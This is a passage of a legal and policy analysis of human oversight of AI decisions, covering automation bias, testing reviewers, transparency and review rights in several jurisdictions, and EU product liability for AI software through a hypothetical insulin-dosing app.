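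A number that people see early tends to anchor their judgment, so the officer could read the file and record a provisional decision before the score appears. This fits the pathology experiment, in which experts who had already committed themselves seldom crossed the threshold, though the comparison is loose. It also takes longer, so the bank could reserve this method for cases near the cut-off. The system could also withhold its output when it is unsure, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this increased the number of cases that clinicians missed.

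*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is right, from people trained to detect failures in AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans probably needs both, because a loan officer may see that one refusal is odd without realising that the system has begun to refuse every self-employed applicant.

None of this can be checked without records. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep any system-generated logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of the documentation required by financial law. Those logs may record that the system produced a score of 52 but not whether anyone opened the file. The bank should also record when the officer opened the file, what he decided before and after he saw the score, and why. Six months is also a short time to keep records of loans, since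 they may take years to go wrong.

### Testing oversight by checklist or experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to check whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This costs little and can expose a bank that has done nothing about oversight, but a loan officer who never opens an applicant's file could still pass all three checks.

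In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs they detect and how accurately they override them. The bank could also give a new screen to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare the two groups' results. Langer and colleagues warn that such tests need time and specialist skills, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

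Even a fairly large test may not establish whether review does more good than harm. Suppose the bank mixes 1,100 old cases with known answers into its officers' normal work, 100 with a wrong recommendation and 1,000 with a right one. The officers correct 40 of the wrong ones and spoil 20 of the right ones. Allowing for chance, the true correction rate is probably between 30% and 50%, and the true spoiling rate between about 1% and 3%. If 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, the review is useless if officers spoil much more than 2% of the right ones, so the bank could not tell from this test whether the review helps overall. It could tell that officers miss about half the errors or more, which would be reason enough to change something. Software firms can more easily run larger tests because they can pool results from many banks.

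An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make such tests mandatory. In an experiment by the same researchers, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require an experiment, but it is hard to see how else a bank that decides thousands of loans a year could show that its oversight is effective.

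### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseer.

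His best example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges' discretion. Green replies that a court with doubts about the score should have examined it. He also finds a contradiction in the ruling. A score that judges may use only to support a sentence they would have imposed anyway has no purpose, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

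Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. Under his proposal, the agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. He does not want to abandon human review or ban algorithms.

The evidence is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the lung pathology trial is another favourable case. The AI Act also gives providers separate duties on accuracy and data, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met them, so the Act does not offer oversight as a substitute for quality. Human review also has some value that error counts do not measure, because a person can listen to an applicant whose circumstances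 fit no category.

These replies weaken Green's argument but do not defeat it. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment behaved much as he would have predicted. The AI Act's separate quality requirements help only if someone enforces them, and most providers of listed systems assess themselves. An officer who does not read the file is not listening to the applicant. Public approval would make little sense for a private bank's scoring model, but the written justification would still be useful. Before relying on its officers, the bank should be able to show that the system is accurate enough to use and that their review improves on the system's results.

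### Agents that act faster than people can check

The loan system waits for an officer, but an AI agent can carry out a series of actions on its own. Suppose the bank has an agent that continually reassesses customers' creditworthiness, lowers their credit limits and blocks cards, taking 3,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who needed 30 seconds for each action could check 120 an hour, so the bank would need 25 reviewers working without a break to check them all.

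The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983, in a paper that the European Union briefing quotes. Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She concluded that the person monitoring it can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Article 14 allows for this up to a point. It requires oversight to match the system's autonomy and risks, but does not require a person to approve every action. The bank could let the agent make small, reversible changes, and could watch the overall pattern and sample the rest. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, the bank would need a record of what the agent did, not just what it predicted.

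The power to stop the agent is of limited use because the agent keeps acting until someone intervenes. If a manager takes ten minutes to notice a fault and press the button, the agent completes another 500 actions. Stopping it does not undo them, and the power to "reverse" an output does little for a customer whose card has already failed at a hospital pharmacy. The Act also requires that the agent stop in a safe state, so the bank has to decide in advance what happens to customers whose cases are half finished.

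The agent should therefore have to wait for a person's approval before taking actions that are harmful and hard to undo. The two-person rule for biometric matches already imposes this kind of wait. The bank would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for, and reviewers could still become careless about approving requests, so it should keep such requests few. It is difficult to argue that people can oversee the agent "effectively" if it can cause serious, irreversible harm before anyone can intervene, even if the bank monitors it closely.

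## Transparency, explanation and oversight duties outside the EU

If the refused applicant lived in Seoul, Shanghai or London, her best claim to an explanation would be under a privacy or credit law, because AI laws outside the EU mostly deal with labels, notices and research. In the United States, she would have a stronger claim under a federal credit law from the 1970s than under any state AI law.

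The table compares seven jurisdictions on five questions as of early December 2026. It includes privacy laws where they cover something the AI law does not.

| | Must people know that AI is in use? | Must someone explain the decision? | Can a person get a human review? | Who enforces? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, for high-impact and generative AI | Yes, if fully automated (privacy law) | Sometimes (privacy law) | Science ministry; privacy commission | ₩30 million under the AI Basic Act |
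| Japan | No | No | No | Nobody, but the government can investigate and advise | None |
| China | Yes, through labels on generated content | Yes, if the impact is major (privacy law) | People can refuse a solely automated decision (privacy law) | Cyberspace Administration and others | ¥50 million or 5% of turnover under privacy law |
| UK | Yes, if no human is meaningfully involved | Yes, in the same cases | Yes, in the same cases | Data protection regulator | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
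| California, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, before use | Yes, on request | Yes, or an opt-out, with exceptions | Privacy agency; attorney general | $2,663 per violation, $7,988 if intentional |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, before use | Only the system's role | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" | Attorney general alone | $20,000 per violation |
| New York City, hiring and promotion only | Yes, ten business days before use | No | No | Consumer and worker protection department | $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |

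### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services using high-impact or generative AI must tell users so in advance and label generated output. High-impact uses include loan screening. For these uses, Article 34 also requires human supervision and a plan for explaining results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible.

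The Act may still not help the loan applicant much. Companies must give the notice to "users", and the Act defines people affected by a system separately. She could argue that she uses the bank's online loan service, but the bank might reply that it is the user and she is only an affected person. The maximum fine is also small, at less than €20,000, and a company without an explanation plan risks a fine only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The science ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

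Someone with a false missed payment on her credit record would do better under South Korea's credit information law. Since 2020 it has let people ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, the main criteria and the data behind it. They can then submit information in their favour, have errors corrected and ask for a new calculation.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, mainly encourages AI research and use. Its principles mention transparency, and companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act gives nobody a right to a notice, an explanation or a review. If an AI system harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance. A Japanese bank that sent the one-line refusal letter would not breach the Act.

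China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, are much stricter but cover only generated content. Providers must add visible or audible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads, and mark a post as suspected AI content if they find traces of generation but no declaration. People who post AI-generated content must declare it themselves, so the measures apply to the private individuals whom the EU's AI Act leaves out. A provider may supply output without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

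Unlike the measures above, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law would let a loan applicant find out why a bank's automated system refused her. Since November 2021, people have been able to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major impact on their rights and interests, and to refuse a decision made only by a machine. On paper this is close to the EU's right to an explanation, but the law does not specify what the explanation must contain.

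### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

Until 5 February 2026, UK law restricted solely automated decisions in the same way as the EU's GDPR. On that date, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the restriction with Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now let software take significant decisions based on most kinds of personal data, as long as it provides safeguards. The old restriction still applies, in modified form, to sensitive data such as health records.

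The safeguards apply to a significant decision made with "no meaningful human involvement". The company must then give the person information about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Her right of access still covers the logic behind the decision.

Parliament did not define "meaningful" in detail. The Act requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what does and doesn't count. The involvement of the loan officer who confirmed the refusal without opening the file would almost certainly fail the test, so the applicant would get the safeguards. An officer who spent two minutes on the file is a harder case, but if he has never departed from a score in a thousand cases, it is difficult to see what his involvement changed.

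The UK has probably made automated decisions easier for lenders while taking little away from this applicant. She can no longer argue that the bank had no right to automate the decision, but she can still get the reason for it and a second look, which are what she wants. The courts are a larger risk for her, because UK judges may take account of the two EU rulings on credit scores, but those rulings came after Brexit and do not bind them.

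### New York City: a disclosure duty that few employers seemed to follow

New York City's Local Law 144 has been enforceable since 5 July 2023, which makes it one of the few AI disclosure laws with a track record. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require the employer to explain a rejection or have anyone reconsider it.

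In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can decide that the score is just one factor among several and that the law does not apply. It does not have to tell anyone about this decision or explain it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has a good argument for being exempt,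 or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The city did little to find out which was which. The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

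The fines can add up because each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Using one unaudited tool for a year could in theory cost $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364, or $546,500 in total. That would worry a rational employer if it expected anyone to check. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, because a candidate who never received a notice usually doesn't know that a tool rejected her.

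### California: real human review takes a system out of the rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must comply with from 1 January 2027, have a similar exception. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), which was written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP and compares the California and Colorado rules, California's rules cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

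This test is more demanding than New York's because it concerns what the reviewer does. The loan officer in our example had the authority but analysed nothing, so his signature would not exempt the bank's system from the rules. But the business is still the first to judge whether it passes. It can also pass by having its staff read every file, even if they then accept the system's output almost every time. Experiments on automation bias suggest that many would.

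Before using the system, a business must tell the people covered by the rules which categories of their data affect the output, what role a human plays and how it would make the decision if they opted out. On request, it must explain how the system processed their information and disclose the output. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do a job, provided the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

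The rules mostly don't apply to small businesses. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a business that meets any one of three thresholds: annual revenue of about $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing data.

A bigger gap affects the car loan. The rules list lending among the significant decisions, but California's privacy act exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what a bank collects from a personal loan applicant. The applicant would therefore have a stronger claim under these rules against an employer or landlord than against her bank.

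### How Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Lawmakers postponed its start date from February to June 2026 after technology companies complained about cost, StateScoop reported.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the Act. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Pages that describe the 2024 Act as Colorado's AI law, or give 30 June 2026 as its starting date, are out of date.

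The replacement deals largely with notices, data and review. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

A less noticed change is that the new Act does not require companies to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, as the 2024 Act would have. A rejected job applicant may therefore not learn why she was rejected. The company must instead give her a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. On request, it must also give the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the system used.

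Federal law gives loan applicants more protection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, at least on request. Under the Act's regulations, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the bureau that supplied it. The Colorado Act lets lenders use the federal notice to meet their state duties if it contains everything that both laws require.

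### Colorado's definition of human review

The Colorado General Assembly has written the clearest definition of human review in any of these laws. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the task
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went in and the principal factors behind it.

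The loan officer fails on at least the second and fourth points. However, nobody has to carry out this kind of review before a decision. A person can request it only after an adverse outcome, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A few minutes of an officer's time seems reasonable for a €12,000 car loan, but an employer that rejects 50,000 online applications a year will probably claim that reviewing them is not commercially reasonable.

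The Act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, so, as in New York, a company could decide that its software was only a minor factor and do nothing. The attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October try to prevent this with a presumption, which Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, describes in a submission (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The rules would presume that an output had a material influence if it concerned the person the decision was about, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut this, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

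Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A well-trained officer who works through the file and happens to agree with the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often the more accurate the software is. He also points out that the Act requires the output to "affect the outcome". Both points are fair, but the company can answer the presumption with its own records, while an applicant cannot prove what an officer was thinking. New York's experience suggests the risk of letting a company settle the question privately. The presumption seems worth keeping, though a company with good records should be able to rebut it easily.

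The dispute over data sources matters more to someone with a false record. Under the draft, a company would have to name its sources, including data brokers, courts and former employers, and would generally have to disclose the score on request. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only categories of sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", because tracing every source through a chain of vendors may be impossible. Crenshaw also objects that disclosing the score could help people reverse-engineer the model. The concern about tracing is reasonable for sources several steps removed. But a person cannot correct a mistake at an unnamed agency, and the Act lists "sources" separately from "categories".

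### Who will enforce the Colorado Act, and when

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists the public hearing for 26 October, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. The office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but the Chamber wants a delay of at least a year or another binding grace period.

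Companies may already be temporarily protected from enforcement. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge in *xAI v. Weiser* ordered the attorney general not to start enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same session. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case, covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to make that request, and it had not done so by mid-November.

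If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January 2027 to file. If the court then ruled on 31 March, the attorney general could act only on violations after 14 April, and never on those from the preceding three and a half months. The order's wording doesn't limit it to xAI, so a bank in Denver could presumably rely on it too. The parties could ask the court to change the order, and xAI may lose interest now that the duty it objected to most is gone. The order sets no end date if xAI never files, so someone would have to ask the court to lift it.

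Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the Act creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

After that the penalties could be serious. Colorado enforces the Act through its general consumer protection law, which sets a maximum of $20,000 per violation. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* gave the same figure for the 2024 Act. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so a bank that failed to notify 500 refused applicants would risk up to $10 million. But the state has set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work will need four tenths of one employee. Even though the Act applies for only half of that financial year, this is very little for a law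 that covers lending, housing, hiring, education, insurance and public benefits. Colorado may therefore have the same problem with enforcement as New York, even if it has fixed the problem with scope.

### Which laws copy the OECD

Legislators have borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system more readily than its principles. South Korea's definition follows it closely, referring to varying levels of autonomy and adaptability and to outputs that influence real or virtual environments. Colorado's 2024 Act copied it almost word for word, but the law that replaced the Act covers any technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce an output that helps someone make a decision about a person. The new definition probably covers a scoring formula that a bank's staff wrote by hand, which the OECD's definition does not. Crenshaw has asked the attorney general to exclude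 simple cut-off rules of this kind.

South Korea's AI Basic Act also comes closest to the OECD's principle on explanation. It states as a general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. That qualifier limits the principle in much the same way as the OECD's "where feasible and useful".

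Elsewhere, the rules resemble the OECD Recommendation only in general terms. The UK's rules come from EU data protection law, and California's come from its own privacy act. Japan's Act has its own definition but directs the government to write guidelines that reflect international norms. China's labelling measures go well beyond the Recommendation.

### Can the federal government override the state laws?

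As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general, so the California, Colorado and New York City rules stand. President Trump wants to change this. His executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration followed with a legislative framework, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge a state law in court or to attach conditions to federal money, but it cannot repeal the law, so a company that stopped sending notices because of the order would have no defence.

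The suit against Colorado shows that litigation can affect a state law without a judgment. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the 2024 Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. No court has ruled on this argument, but the state agreed to suspend enforcement and then repealed the Act. The argument does not apply to the replacement, which no longer contains that duty. A challenge to the notices would need another basis, such as xAI's First Amendment claim, since companies sometimes argue that compulsory disclosures are compelled speech. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the administration's July 2026 proposal against state AI laws still singled out the Colorado Act, which the state had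 repealed two months earlier.

Congress could override state laws but has repeatedly held back. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), proposed a shorter override. The draft targeted state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it might not have affected a bank's duty to tell applicants that it uses a scoring system. By December, however, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, including a revised one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws.

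Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Companies that operate in several states should therefore prepare for the state rules to apply on 1 January. For most, the cheapest option is probably to write one notice that meets California's more detailed requirements and use it in Colorado too, adding the description of the system's role that Colorado requires after a refusal.

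## Product liability in the EU from 9 December 2026

In the EU, someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer under product liability law. This is strict liability, so the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Fines for breaking the rules on notices, explanations and oversight go to the state, so they don't compensate the injured person.

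The EU has had product liability rules since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces them for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes claims easier to prove when outsiders cannot see how a product works.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the refused car loan is a poor example. A better one is a man with type 1 diabetes who pays €10 a month for an app that calculates how much insulin he needs with each meal. The app uses a machine-learning model and readings from his glucose sensor. It sends the dose to his insulin pump after 20 seconds unless he changes it, but to change it he has to open a menu and enter a PIN, which takes about 30 seconds.

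One evening in June 2027 he comes home from a long bike ride and enters his dinner in the app. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, but the developer tested the model on few people who exercise hard, and the instructions do not mention this. The app calculates nine units when he needs four. He sees that nine is too many but runs out of time to change the dose. His blood sugar drops, he faints and he breaks his wrist. He loses €2,700 in earnings and pays €900 for physiotherapy and €350 for new glasses.

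### Is the app a product?

Article 4 of the directive includes software in its definition of a product. Software counts whether a user installs it on a phone or uses it through the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product, as the Austrian app developer Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

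Information is still not a product. In 2021 the CJEU held that a newspaper was not defective even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The app company might argue that a dose is also only information. That argument is weak for an app that controls a pump, because the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution".

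The argument that the answer is information rather than a product is stronger when a general chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose. But the preamble's examples of information are the contents of media files and e-books, which exist before anyone opens them, while a chatbot generates its answer as it runs. The patient therefore seems to have the better case, although the directive does not settle the point.

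Free and open-source software is exempt from the directive if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The directive applies if they charge for the software, or collect personal data for any purpose other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer project's code into its app, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code.

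### When did it reach the market?

The new rules cover only products that reached the EU market, or first came into use there, after 8 December 2026. Older copies of the directive give the date as 9 December, an error that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Because the old directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

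A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even free of charge. EU product rules usually apply this test to each individual item, not to the model. A pump first sold in January 2027 should therefore come under the new law even if the manufacturer has sold identical pumps since 2024. It is less clear what the individual item is when thousands of people download the same app, so let us assume that the man downloaded his copy on the day the app launched.

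An older product can come under the new directive if it is later substantially modified, because the directive then treats it as a new product. The modification can come from a software update or from an AI system's continued learning. It counts as substantial if product safety rules define it that way. If they set no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Suppose an app launched on 1 December 2026 only displayed doses, and an unforeseen update in March 2027 let it control the pump. The new directive would probably apply from that update, whereas an update that only corrected a spelling mistake would not trigger it.

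### Who has to pay?

The man can claim from the company that developed the app, or from one that had it developed or put its own name on it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A shop is normally liable only if no liable company in the EU can be found and the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of his request. The same applies to an online platform that gives consumers the impression that it is the seller.

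The pump manufacturer may also be liable if it authorised the connection or presented the app as part of its own system, because the app then counts as a component within its control. The claimant could then claim the full amount from either company, and the companies would have to divide the cost between themselves. Merely making a connection technically possible does not make the pump manufacturer liable for the app.

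A manufacturer that uses a small software firm's code can agree not to seek repayment from the firm. No contract can limit what either company owes the injured person, so a disclaimer in the app's terms of use would not affect his claim.

The directive generally does not make deployers liable. A hospital that used a defective dosing system would be liable under the directive only if it had also taken on another role, for example by substantially modifying the system. Otherwise, an injured patient would have to sue the hospital under national contract or negligence law.

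### Which losses count?

Article 6 limits compensation to harm suffered by individuals, and only of these kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself, a product damaged by its own defective component, and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

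The directive also covers financial losses that result from a covered harm, so the man can claim the earnings he lost because of his broken wrist. National law determines whether he receives anything for pain and suffering. He can also recover the €350 for his glasses, since the new directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage.

Suppose the woman who was refused the car loan borrowed from another bank and paid €900 more in interest. She could not claim the €900 under the directive, even if she proved that the scoring system was full of errors. The preamble states that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves. The same problem arises with AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. It also reports that, under the directive, a company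 selling an agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for lost money.

She has a better claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which the directive leaves intact. That article entitles people to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of data protection law. She would have to prove a breach, such as the false record or an automated refusal without the required safeguards, and show that it caused her loss. A company escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible. The credit bureau might try to prove this by showing that another company had reported her payment wrongly.

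### Poor instructions, missing warnings and an unusable override

A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what an individual user expected.

A wrong dose does not by itself prove a defect, because people also miscalculate doses and no software is perfect. Suppose the app gives a dangerous dose at one meal in 10,000, while patients who calculate their own doses do so at one in 1,000. The company could argue that its app makes people safer. The directive does not specify whether a court should compare the app with people, with other apps or with neither. Under Article 7(3), the app is not defective merely because a better product exists. However, according to the preamble, life-sustaining medical devices create particularly high expectations of safety.

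The man therefore has a simpler case if he focuses on the context of the calculation. Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including a product's instructions, design, foreseeable use and the needs of its users.

The instructions did not mention hard exercise, which many people with diabetes do. The developer could have discovered the problem by testing more athletes, and could at least have told users who it had tested. The app gave no warning, although it could have asked about exercise before each dose. The override was useless because it took longer than the time available. People with low blood sugar may be confused and slow, so an override for them needs to be especially simple.

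Under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. An app that relies on a tired user to notice every wrong number therefore risks being defective, even if its first screen tells him to check the dose. The design is also hard to defend because the company could have fixed the override at little cost without making the model more accurate.

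A lack of explanation is not a defect in itself. If the app did not show why it had chosen nine units, the man would have to argue that the omission made the app less safe, for instance because a line reading "no exercise today" would have alerted him to the mistake.

### Can breach of a non-binding principle matter?

The OECD principles can matter as evidence. They include providing information about a system's limitations and having mechanisms to override or repair it. Nearly 50 governments and the EU have endorsed them, so the man could argue that the public is entitled to expect an override that works. A court may consider this because Article 7 does not limit the circumstances a court can take into account.

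The argument probably would not add much. The principles contain phrases such as "as appropriate", and a judge does not need them to see that an override that takes 30 seconds is useless within a 20-second limit. Technical standards and expert evidence on similar apps would be more specific. The company's own promises are likely to matter even more, because Article 7 lists a product's presentation as a factor. If the company advertised that it followed the OECD principles and that users were "always in control", the man could rely on those claims. A principle is most useful where no binding rule or standard yet covers the feature in dispute.

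### How opacity costs the defendant

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could benefit if nobody else understood its product. The new directive reduces that advantage in two ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The man could present his medical records and a screenshot of the dose, then ask for the app's logs, the test results for people who exercise, and complaints from other users.

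The court can also require the company to present this evidence in an easily accessible and understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. If the court does so, a file of millions of model weights would not be enough, and the company may have to create a new document, such as a table showing what data the app used and how the dose changed when the developer varied the exercise level. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. Defendants can ask for evidence too, so the man might have to hand over his exercise records.

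Article 10 sets out when the court must presume a defect or a causal link. The company can rebut these presumptions.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose the required evidence | Defect | The company withholds the dose logs |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The app has no log, although safety law requires one |
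| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect | The app sends 90 units instead of nine |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A proven overdose is followed by fainting |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Experts cannot trace why the model chose nine units |

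The last row matters most for neural networks. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of complex technology, and having to explain an AI system's inner workings as a possible difficulty for claimants. The man has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but he does not have to prove that difficulty or explain what makes the model hard to understand.

UNESCO called transparency "necessary" for liability regimes to work, and the EU uses these presumptions as a substitute where transparency is missing. They also give developers a financial reason to keep good records and use models they can explain, because a company whose app worked properly can rebut a presumption much more easily if it can reconstruct the app's calculation.

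Businesses have reason to worry about fairness. The German chambers of commerce asked legislators to keep the disclosure rules procedurally fair (DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026)). The final presumption could also let a court presume both a defect and causation when they are probably not both true. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the fall. It might consider each likely and presume both, although the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

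That is a real drawback, but the company is much better placed than the patient to find out what happened. The presumption also applies only after disclosure has failed to resolve the difficulty. Courts should probably still be cautious about presuming both a defect and a causal link when the evidence for each is weak.

### Are Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act product safety requirements?

Neither the AI Act nor the directive states expressly whether Articles 13 and 14 of the Act are "mandatory product safety requirements". If they are, a court would presume that a system was defective once an injured person proved that it had poor instructions or inadequate human oversight.

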